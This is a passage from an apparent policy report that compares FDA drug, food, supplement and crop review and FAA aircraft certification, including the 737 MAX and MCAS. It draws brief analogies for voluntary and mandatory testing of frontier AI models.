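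A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Sacks and colleagues cite an estimate that one in six drugs entering human trials eventually wins approval. Out of 100 drugs that start trials, then, about 17 reach the market. If 73.5% of applications succeed in the end, those 17 approvals come from about 23 applications. Companies have dropped the other 77 drugs before applying, and the FDA finally turns away about six. For every drug that the agency keeps off the market by refusing it, companies give up on about thirteen by themselves. (The two percentages come from different groups of drugs, so the ratio is only approximate.)

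The FDA can be credited with only some of the 77. Some of those drugs made people ill in phase 1, and the company would have stopped anyway. Others failed because a competitor got there first or the money ran out. But without a regulator, companies might well have sold some of the drugs that did no obvious harm but did not work, and the review of pre-1962 products suggests that companies used to do so on a large scale. Many drugs that fail in phase 2 are of this kind, so companies probably drop well over six in 100 because of the FDA, though nobody can say how many more.

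Companies often learn from FDA-required trials that these drugs do not work. The AI Now Institute adds that the agency's requirements have expanded public understanding of how drugs work.

The data on refusals also limit Carpenter's argument. Half of all applications in the Sacks study failed the first time, and Sacks and colleagues describe several of the most common faults, such as a badly chosen dose, as potentially preventable. Companies that had accurately anticipated the FDA's demands would have made fewer of these mistakes. Some may have knowingly applied with weak evidence, because a complete response letter delays a drug but does not rule out later approval. Companies seem to anticipate the FDA better when deciding whether to abandon a drug than when planning the details of a trial.

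### Fewer new drugs, and later ones

If companies drop drugs because they expect a refusal, some of those drugs will be good ones. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 wholly new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. His estimate stayed close to the old level, and he attributed the whole gap between it and the actual number to the amendments.

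Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been worthless. He reasoned that if ineffective drugs had often fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them. He found little sign of this and concluded that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries that had not passed the American law. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation caused some of the American decline and that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, caused much of the rest.

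From 1964, Britain also had a committee of experts review new drugs. The committee had no legal power, but the industry's associations had promised that their members would not sell a drug against its advice. The British figures may therefore understate the burden of review.

Peltzman's test of drug effectiveness also depends on doctors noticing when a drug does not work. The panels that reviewed the pre-1962 products found more than a thousand that doctors had kept prescribing without adequate evidence. This is a serious objection to his estimate of the benefits, but it does not affect his count of new drugs, and the amendments very probably did reduce that number. FDA officials answered that the most important advances continued at about the same rate and that the missing drugs were mostly minor. But they were defending their own agency, and judgements of a drug's importance are highly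 debatable.

Another complaint was that new drugs reached Americans late. In 1973 the physician William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States over the previous decade. Among drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many had arrived first in Britain as in the United States. Among those available in only one, Britain had nearly four times as many. People began to call this the "drug lag". Wardell's best-known example was practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, which he thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Similar drugs without this defect did help heart patients, and Americans had waited longer for them, so the example supports both the complaint about delay and the case for caution.

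Critics of the FDA also argue that its officials have a reason to be too slow. When a reviewer approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but patients who die because a reviewer delayed a good drug rarely know that it could have saved them. This was a fair description of the agency in the 1970s. It became less accurate in the 1980s, when AIDS patients who knew which drugs they were waiting for protested outside the FDA's headquarters.

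### User fees and deadlines

Congress responded to the delays in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay a fee with each application, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and commit to deadlines. According to the US General Accounting Office, the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

A drug still has to wait if the FDA misses a deadline, because the law did not bring back the 1938 rule. The agency has a reason to meet its deadlines because the programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. The current version runs to September 2027, and the FDA drew up its goals after talking with the industry, patient groups and others.

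By the 2000s the lag had largely disappeared. Downing and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012 that the FDA's median total review time for new drugs was 322 days, compared with 366 at the European agency and 393 in Canada. The money and staff had reduced the delay while the FDA kept its veto, which suggests that a good part of the lag came from a shortage of reviewers.

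Critics now worried that the FDA was reviewing drugs too quickly. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. They suspected that reviewers had hurried. FDA staff disputed the data. The General Accounting Office had earlier compared the eight years before the fees with the eight years after and found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety had barely risen, from 3.1% to 3.5%. The numbers of drugs were small, and neither study settles the question, but the pattern around deadlines is a reason to be careful about setting tight ones.

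Pressure for faster reviews continues. In 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, started a pilot programme of vouchers meant to cut some reviews to one or two months. The agency awarded 22 vouchers. It has awarded none since Makary left in May 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), but the health department says the pilot is still going.

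### Studies promised after approval

Faster approval often leaves questions to be answered after the drug is on sale. The FDA can approve a drug and require the company to run further studies, for instance on a suspected side effect or on children. Before 2007 it could only ask for most such studies and could not order a new warning on the label. It negotiated with Merck for more than a year over heart risks on the label of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to require safety studies after approval, order label changes and fine companies that did not comply.

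In a 2017 New England Journal of Medicine article, Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported on the status of studies that the FDA had requested or required in 2009 and 2010. There were 614 of these studies, according to The Rheumatologist. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54%, another 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% had not started.

FDA officials objected that the researchers had mixed compulsory studies with voluntary ones, and had counted as "not started" some studies that the agency had cancelled or that companies had begun and then ended (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). By the agency's count, 88% of the compulsory studies were on schedule. Both figures can be right, because a study with a distant deadline can be on schedule without having begun. The FDA's objections to the definitions are reasonable,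 but they don't answer the main complaint, because doctors were still waiting for close to half of the results.

The agency also confirmed that it had never fined a company for missing one of these requirements, ten years after it gained the power to do so. Mezher found one warning letter, sent to a Merck subsidiary over a late study of two diabetes drugs.

*FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the most recent figures, which are for the 2024 financial year. Of the 1,636 open compulsory studies, 1,147 (70%) were on schedule. Of the 316 that the FDA had imposed in 2018, companies had completed 35% and were late with 24%. Among voluntary studies, 80% were on schedule. Companies may volunteer for easier studies, which could explain the difference, but the legal duty has clearly not kept all the compulsory ones on schedule.

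Before approval, a company can't put off a phase 3 trial and sell the drug anyway, so the FDA doesn't need fines to get the results. After approval, the company is already earning revenue from the drug, and a further study can only add expense or, if the result is bad, reduce sales.

### Accelerated approval

This problem is worst for drugs that the FDA approves on provisional evidence. Under accelerated approval, which the agency introduced in 1992 largely in response to AIDS, a company can win approval by showing an effect on a measure that the FDA considers "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", such as tumour size or the amount of a protein in the muscles. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

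Patients with fatal diseases can get a drug years earlier this way. But the company sells the drug during the confirmatory trial, and a slow trial delays any bad results that could end those sales. Patients may also be unwilling to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo when they can get the drug from their own doctor.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a withdrawal can take. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and the FDA withdrew approval only in April 2023. If the same trial had come before approval, the company could not have sold the drug during those years.

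In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The same law simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug when the trial fails or the company does not pursue it properly. The first change lets the agency demand a trial while it can still refuse approval. The company must then spend money on the trial and recruit patients before it gets approval, which makes the trial harder to neglect afterwards. The trial can still fall behind schedule, and the law does not require it to finish before sales begin.

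### Sarepta and Elevidys

In July 2025 the FDA dealt with Sarepta Therapeutics over both drugs in trials and a drug already on sale, Elevidys. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023, although some of the agency's scientists doubted that it worked, according to an AP story. A year later the agency gave it full approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk. Its use in patients who could no longer walk still depended on a confirmatory trial.

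Two teenage boys who had taken Elevidys died of liver failure, and in June 2025 Sarepta stopped shipping it for patients who could not walk. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, then died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for another form of muscular dystrophy. According to Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025), the company told the FDA of that death on 3 July. Sarepta did not mention the death when it announced a new warning and 500 redundancies in mid-July.

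On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials of the related therapies on clinical hold, which required them to stop. The same day it asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, but did not order it to, and Sarepta refused. The company said that it saw no new safety problem in patients who could walk, and that the therapy which had killed the third patient used a different dose and manufacturing process.

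The FDA can take a drug off the market, but AP reported that the procedure can last months or years, so the agency usually asks the company informally to withdraw the drug, and companies almost always comply. Since 1962 the government has also had a quicker power to remove drugs that pose an imminent hazard. It used that power against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977 and has hardly used it since.

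Sarepta refused for three days, then agreed on Monday 21 July to pause all American shipments of Elevidys from the end of the next day. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* quotes Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, who said that keeping a "productive and positive working relationship" with the FDA had required the pause. Sarepta needed the FDA to agree to a new label for Elevidys and to let it restart the trials, and it would need approval for any later product. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's point about companies that need future approvals.

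Sarepta was also under other pressures to pause. Its shares had fallen by more than 35% on the Friday, and a large children's hospital in Los Angeles had already stopped giving the therapy. Analysts at Jefferies thought the pause made sense partly for that reason, and noted that Sarepta could legally resume whenever it liked. Ingram's explanation is believable, but he also had a reason to sound cooperative, and we cannot tell from this episode how much each pressure mattered.

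The pause was short. An 8-year-old boy in Brazil had also died after receiving Elevidys, but investigators from the FDA and the Brazilian authorities concluded that the therapy had not caused his death. The FDA then recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk, and the company did so before the end of July, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). In November the FDA approved a new label submitted by Sarepta. It carried the agency's most prominent warning, for liver injury, and limited the therapy to patients aged four and over who can walk.

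## Food ingredients, supplements and engineered crops: FDA review without a power to refuse

The FDA also runs review programmes for engineered crops, food ingredients and supplements, but unlike drugs, these products can go on sale without its approval. Of the programmes with decades of results, these are the closest comparison to advisory AI testing. Nearly all crop developers have taken part, but many makers of food ingredients and supplements have not. Several ingredients have turned up in food after the FDA questioned their safety.

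| | Engineered crops | Self-certified food ingredients | Supplements with a new ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company notify the FDA before selling? | No | No | Yes, 75 days before |
| Can the FDA refuse in advance? | No | No | No |
| If the FDA does nothing | The company can sell | The company can sell | The company can sell after 75 days |
| What the FDA must show to remove the product | That the food is unsafe or contains an unapproved additive | That experts do not generally recognise the use as safe | That the product poses an unreasonable risk, or that too little evidence exists to rule one out |

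### Engineered crops

In 1992 the FDA announced that most foods from genetically engineered plants would not need approval, because the substances the new genes added were generally similar to ones already in food. It invited developers to consult it before selling these foods. According to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, the developer sends in a summary of its own safety assessment, and staff check for new toxins, new allergens and changes in nutrition, and ask for any missing information. Once staff have no more questions, the FDA says so in a letter and reminds the developer that it is still legally responsible for the food's safety.

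The FDA completed its first consultation in 1994. By April 2019 it had completed 184, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019). No developer is widely known to have sold an engineered food crop in the United States without consulting. In 2001 the FDA proposed making notice compulsory but never finished the rule, and developers continued to consult voluntarily. Participation is less clear for genome-edited crops, where developers usually alter the plant's own DNA. For some of these crops, the FDA now offers a meeting that involves no formal evaluation.

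Consulting the FDA adds little to a crop developer's costs, because other regulators already require much of the work. The Department of Agriculture oversees an engineered plant until it grants the plant "non-regulated" status, according to FDA's *Biotech Consultation Procedures* (2011). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve crops that produce their own pesticide, and many importing countries require their own safety approval. BIO (2017), the biotechnology industry's trade association, wrote that its members did not find the FDA's requests for information unduly burdensome.

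Skipping the FDA would also be risky. Grain from thousands of farms passes through shared elevators and ships, so one unwanted variety can spoil sales for everybody. In 2000 StarLink, a maize that the EPA had allowed only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells, and food companies recalled about 300 products. In 2013 China began turning away American maize that contained a Syngenta variety it had not yet approved. Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims, mostly from farmers. Syngenta had completed its American reviews, so the case shows how much a buyer's objection can cost, not what happens to a developer that skips the FDA. Nobody has tried skipping the FDA, so we cannot tell which of food companies, courts or foreign governments would punish a developer most.

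The effects of the consultations are harder to determine. The FDA considers a consultation complete only when it has resolved every issue, and its public inventory, *Final Biotechnology Consultations*, lists only completed ones, so crops that developers dropped before then don't appear. In 2003 Doug Gurian-Sherman, a former EPA scientist working for a consumer group, examined 14 consultations. He reported that the FDA had asked for more data in six of them and that the developers had failed to supply it in three of those six.

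The best-known abandoned crop is a soybean to which Pioneer Hi-Bred had added a Brazil-nut protein. The company dropped it in the 1990s after tests showed that people allergic to Brazil nuts would react to it. The FDA's policy called for such tests, but Pioneer would probably have dropped the soybean even without that policy, because anyone it harmed would have had an easy case in court.

### Ingredients that companies certify themselves

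The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 requires FDA approval for substances added to food, but exempts those that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Neltner and Maffini (2014) argue in *Generally Recognized as Secret*, a report for the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), that Congress meant the exemption for obvious cases such as vinegar. In *Setting the Record Straight on GRAS*, the food lawyers Carvajal and McColl (2014) reply that the FDA's first list of such substances already included dozens of emulsifiers, antioxidants and other additives. Today a company can decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies and put it in food without telling anyone.

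Since 1998, companies have been able to send the FDA a notice with their evidence. The agency answers that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient, unless the company asks it to stop the review. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported the results for the 274 notices filed up to 2008 in *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010). The FDA had no questions about 211 of them (77%) and found the evidence insufficient in 16. Companies withdrew another 41, and six were pending. By October 2009, companies had resubmitted 22 of the 57 notices that were withdrawn or found insufficient.

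A company can keep selling its product after either outcome. In FDA records that Neltner and Maffini obtained, one company learned that its notice was about to fail and asked to withdraw it. It then asked whether it could still sell the product, and the FDA officer said yes.

Food Safety News' *Report Identifies Chemicals Quietly Added to Food Under GRAS* names four substances that NRDC found listed as ingredients in foods even though companies had withdrawn notices for them. One was EGCG, a compound found in green tea. Its manufacturer had withdrawn two notices after questions from the FDA, according to CSPI, a consumer group. Other companies can make the same substances, so these findings do not prove that the companies that withdrew the notices supplied the substances in those foods. Many companies later returned with better evidence. Neltner and Maffini found 54 that had withdrawn a notice,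 submitted a revised one and received a final review.

Other companies never sent a notice. Neltner and Maffini identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on sale under undisclosed safety decisions. Their count includes companies that did not answer their letters, so it is a better measure of secrecy than of danger. The FDA does not know how many ingredients it has missed. Food Ingredients First cites an outside estimate of about 1,000 as of 2011, which the FDA says it cannot verify.

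About 20 companies told Neltner and Maffini why they had not notified the FDA. Their most common worry was that competitors could learn how to copy the product from the notices, which the agency posts online. Some wanted to save money, and several did not want to wait, although they could legally have sold the ingredient during the review.

Suppliers still have a commercial reason to seek FDA review. FDA officials and industry representatives told GAO that food manufacturers may prefer or require an ingredient that the FDA has reviewed, so a "no questions" letter helps to sell it. But reviewers have to keep suppliers willing to submit their ingredients. One reviewer wrote to a company that the FDA could not require anything because "we don't want to frighten anyone away". The Pew Charitable Trusts likewise warned that companies might volunteer less if the FDA asked tougher questions. An advisory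 AI tester that depends on developers for access has the same reason to go easy on them.

Carvajal and McColl object that the FDA has strong powers over food already on sale. It does not have to prove that an ingredient injured anyone, only that experts do not generally recognise its use as safe. They point out that several companies stopped selling caffeinated foods as soon as the agency said it would investigate. The objection holds where the FDA knows about the ingredient, but GAO found that the agency would struggle to trace a health problem to an ingredient it had never heard of. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour. The seller soon recalled the dish, but the FDA did not declare the flour an unapproved additive until 2024.

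### The proposal to require notice

On 10 March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to stop companies from marketing self-certified ingredients without notifying the agency, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). Seventeen months later the FDA published a proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026). The public can comment until 9 December 2026, according to HHS, the health department. Companies would have 18 months to comply after the rule took effect.

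Under the rule, companies could still self-certify an ingredient as safe, and could sell it before notifying the FDA or while the agency reviewed the notice (Henderson, 2026, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*). A company would still have met its duty to notify if the FDA replied unfavourably, though not if it withdrew its notice. After an unfavourable reply, the FDA would have to decide whether to act against the product.

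A missing notice would not automatically make an ingredient unlawful, according to the law firm AGG's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026), but the FDA would consider it when choosing which products to investigate. AGG also expects a court challenge, because the FDA said in 2016 that it had no express authority to require these notices. CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step but criticised its lack of clear enforcement. FDA officials defended it at an October webinar, saying that it would give them and the public a clearer picture of what enters the food supply (NutraIngredients, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, 2026), which seems a fair description of what it would achieve.

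### Supplements and the ephedra ban

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 treats vitamins, herbs and similar products as a kind of food. A company needs no permission to sell them. If a supplement contains an ingredient that was not on the American market before 15 October 1994, the company must usually send the FDA evidence of its safety 75 days before selling it. The FDA can object, but if the company sells the product anyway, the government must take action and prove that the product breaks the law.

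Few companies seem to have sent adequate notices. In 2012 the physician Pieter Cohen reported that the FDA had received them for only 170 new ingredients since 1994, while the number of supplements on sale had grown from about 4,000 to more than 50,000. Many of those products used old ingredients and needed no notice, so the comparison overstates how often companies evaded the requirement. But Neltner and Maffini found that several supplement makers appeared to get around it by certifying an ingredient as safe for food, which could also exempt it from notice when used in supplements.

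Companies did not have to notify the FDA before selling ephedra because it was already on sale in 1994. They sold the herb, which contains the stimulant ephedrine, for weight loss and energy.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1997 | The FDA proposed dose limits and warnings, after more than 800 reports of illness and at least 17 reported deaths |
| July 1999 | Congressional auditors criticised the evidence behind the dose limits |
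| April 2000 | The FDA withdrew the proposed limits |
| August 2002 | Metabolife, a leading seller, gave the FDA more than 13,000 customer complaints |
| February 2003 | Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died after taking ephedra |
| February 2004 | The FDA published a ban, which took effect in April |
| August 2006 | An appeals court upheld the ban, overturning a 2005 ruling against it |

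The ban took effect almost seven years after the FDA first proposed limits. By then the agency had received reports of about 155 deaths, but these did not prove that ephedra was the cause, since some users would have had heart attacks or strokes anyway. A review by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found only two deaths after ephedra use, and three after ephedrine use, that had no other apparent explanation in the records. This uncertainty kept ephedra on sale, whereas it would have kept a new drug off the market until the company ran a better study.

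Companies also controlled much of the evidence. Metabolife had no legal duty to pass its customers' complaints on to the FDA, and auditors later found 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures or deaths among them. Congress did not require companies to report serious side effects until 2006.

Some companies dropped ephedra before the ban. Twinlab announced in 2003 that it would stop making ephedra products, citing the cost of insurance, and the retailer GNC stopped selling them that summer. Liability and reputation changed these companies' conduct only after years of reported deaths, including one that made national news.

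The FDA moved faster against DMAA, another stimulant, because nobody had sent the required notice for it. The agency could act on the missing notice instead of establishing that the ingredient was dangerous, which it had to do with ephedra. In April 2012 it warned ten companies that their products were illegal without the notice. A year later all but one had agreed to stop using DMAA, and the last agreed later that year. The companies were also under other pressure, because the army had already removed DMAA from shops on its bases after two soldiers died.

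### Why crop developers take part

Who buys a product seems to explain much of the difference. Crop developers depend on grain traders and food manufacturers, who have a lot to lose from a recall or a rejected cargo. Food ingredients fall in between. Some buyers ask for an FDA letter, which gives their suppliers a reason to get one, while other suppliers do not notify the agency. Supplement companies sell mostly to shoppers, who seldom know whether the FDA has received a notice.

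The small number of crop developers also helps, because it makes them easy to watch. They completed about seven consultations a year up to 2019, so a crop that skipped the process would have stood out. Tens of thousands of supplements are much harder to track.

Like crop developers, the developers of frontier models are few, well known and dependent on large business customers, so one would expect most of them to accept voluntary testing. But a thorough review adds more to their work, because no other regulator already makes them do most of the same tests, as crop developers must. The public record of crop consultations also includes no clear case of the FDA objecting to a crop that its developer was determined to sell. Food ingredients give a better indication of what happens after such an objection, and some companies there simply withdrew their notices.

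How far this applies to more dangerous products depends partly on liability. Most self-certified ingredients probably do little harm, and FDA officials told GAO that they were not very worried about the ones they had missed. A company that skips the review of a harmless flavouring saves money without hurting anyone. If its product could kill thousands of people, the company would face larger lawsuits and more damage to its reputation, and might welcome outside testing.

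But victims can sue only if they can trace the harm. For decades, companies used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, on their own certification that the oils were safe. In 2013 federal health officials estimated that removing the remaining trans fats from food could prevent about 7,000 deaths a year. Hardly any victims could have shown whose product caused their heart attack.

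A company also cannot pay out more than it has. In a hypothetical example, a product has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its maker is worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can expect to lose only $100 million in court, so it would refuse to spend $200 million on a repair that would save the public five times as much. If a regulator could hold back $500 million of sales until the company made the repair, the company would decide differently, even if it could never pay for the harm.

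## Aircraft certification, delegation and the 737 MAX

A new airliner cannot reach customers until the FAA approves it. In March 2017 the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, even though a single faulty sensor could cause its flight-control software to force the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing 346 people. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but the engineers responsible for certifying it did not know how powerful the software had become.

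The aircraft industry had asked for this kind of regulation. In the early 1920s almost anyone could build an aeroplane and sell seats in it. Crashes were common, and manufacturers believed that the public would not trust flying until the federal government set safety standards. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots and certify aircraft, and in March 1927 the department issued its first type certificate, for the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane. Congress created the FAA in 1958, and the agency then took over this work.

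### From application to certificate

A manufacturer begins the process by applying for a type certificate and briefing the FAA on the design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the rest of the process into phases, which together commonly take five years or more for a large airliner.

The FAA first sets the certification basis, the list of rules that the aircraft must meet. A completely new design must meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies. If the aircraft is a new version of an older type, the manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate. It can then keep an older rule if the change is not significant, if the rule covers a part of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or if meeting the newest rule would be impractical or add little safety.

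The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had certified the MAX under its rules. The MAX had to meet a mixture of rules from 1967, rules current when Boeing applied for certification in 2012, and rules from the years between. Boeing also persuaded the FAA that bringing the cockpit's warning system fully up to the newest standard would be impractical.

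When a design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and the FAA accepted this estimate, which was badly mistaken. In January 2013 two batteries failed, one of them in a fire, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the 787 for about three months.

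The manufacturer next drafts certification plans, which set out how it will show that the design meets each rule. It may propose a test, a calculation, an inspection or a simulation, and the FAA must agree that the method is sound. A drug company, by contrast, may ignore the FDA's advice about a phase 3 trial and risk having its drug rejected.

For critical systems, engineers list the possible failures, judge how bad each would be, and estimate how often it would happen. FAA guidance sets a limit for each level of severity:

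- a "major" failure, which noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work, should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours
- a "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, less than once in 10 million
- a "catastrophic" failure, which could destroy the aircraft, less than once in a billion.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so these estimates depend on assumptions about the equipment and about what pilots will do when it fails.

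The manufacturer then tests parts and flies prototypes. Inspectors check that each prototype matches the drawings. When the FAA is satisfied that the aircraft is ready, it issues a type inspection authorization, which allows official flight tests to begin. For each rule, someone acting for the FAA reviews the evidence and makes a compliance finding, which is a signed statement that the design meets the rule.

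Flight testing is only part of certification. In July 2026 the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, made its last certification flight, to check that the crew could hear a lavatory smoke detector and the cabin speakers. According to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026), the company had completed only 32% of the system safety assessments by then. The FAA certified the aircraft three months later.

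A type certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA examines its factories and quality controls. Every aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate showing that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. FAA staff separately decide what training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to another.

### Why the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees

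A new airliner needs thousands of compliance findings, more than the FAA's engineers could make. Federal law lets the agency delegate the work to qualified private individuals, and at a large manufacturer most of them are the company's own employees. They must follow the same order on type certification, FAA (2017), as government staff.

Delegation saves public money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. It also gives the agency access to specialists who know the aircraft better than any outsider could. A guide that the FAA wrote with the industry described designees as a way to let the agency's staff concentrate their oversight on critical safety areas. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and that only one passenger had died in an accident on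 an American airline in more than ten years. Its members did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed closely involved.

The drawback of delegation is that the employees who decide whether a design passes work for the company seeking approval. Until 2009 the FAA appointed Boeing's designees individually, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Since then Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company selects and manages the staff who act for the FAA, and the FAA supervises the organisation as a whole.

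By 2019 about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, some of whom were new to the work. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The office also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing.

Boeing's procedures also made it harder for its designees to speak to the FAA. Engineers had to try to settle concerns inside the company first. They could have technical conversations with the FAA about its methods, but had to send Boeing's certification organisation a summary afterwards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on these engineers, and the FAA's interviews with them had led to a finding of undue pressure.

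### How MCAS grew

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. In steep turns at high speed, this arrangement tended to pitch the nose up, so the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling rules.

To comply with the FAA's certification requirements, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. This software pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing changed the design because the FAA could refuse certification, although the agency had not yet refused anything.

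Flight tests in 2016 then showed poor handling at low speed when the aircraft was close to stalling. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this as well. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the software had to move it further.

| | Original design | Design the FAA certified |
|---|---|---|
| When MCAS acted | In steep turns at high speed | Also at low speed, close to a stall |
| What set it off | A steep angle of attack together with high g-forces | A steep angle of attack alone |
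| Largest movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. With the requirement for high g-forces, a broken angle sensor would not have set off MCAS in level flight, but after the change it could.

At its top speed of 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS took just over nine seconds to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. Pilots could correct the movement with the switches on their control columns, but MCAS then waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again if the sensor still gave a steep reading.

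Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and react within four seconds, so it classed a false activation of the MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major". Boeing therefore did not have to design the system to tolerate the loss of a sensor. Yet in a Boeing simulator session in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. Several of Boeing's designees knew about this session, and none told the FAA.

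Boeing classed a false activation during more extreme manoeuvres as "hazardous", so it had to show a probability below one in 10 million per flight hour. It counted on the aircraft spending only about a thousandth of its time in that part of its flying range:

1/10,000 (chance of the failure) × 1/1,000 (chance of being in that range) = 1/10,000,000

With this factor, a failure could be a thousand times more frequent and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the factor came from guidance on handling tests and that using it in safety calculations was not standard industry practice.

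The reviewers also criticised the assessment for considering a false MCAS activation in isolation. A faulty angle sensor could also set off a stall warning and cause the two pilots' displays to show different speeds and altitudes while MCAS was moving the stabiliser. Boeing based its assumptions about how crews would respond to a bad sensor on earlier 737s, which did not have MCAS, and never tested the combined workload.

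### What the FAA was told

Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Its description of the system was scattered across several documents, many of them revised from documents for the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from these documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

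Some people at the FAA knew about the change, because Boeing had mentioned it in briefings and the agency's flight-test staff had flown with the new version. But key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training, who needed this information, later told government auditors that they had not heard about the change.

The FAA also did not make the main findings on MCAS. It first kept responsibility for the safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing's designees. For the whole aircraft, it initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

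Boeing had reasons to make MCAS sound unremarkable. A new function could bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training, and the company was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which would have cost Boeing $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft.

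A letter from two senior congressmen, DeFazio and Larsen, describes a Boeing document about presenting MCAS to regulators as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. At least one person involved in the plan was a designee acting for the FAA. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who approved the request thought MCAS acted only in rare high-speed turns.

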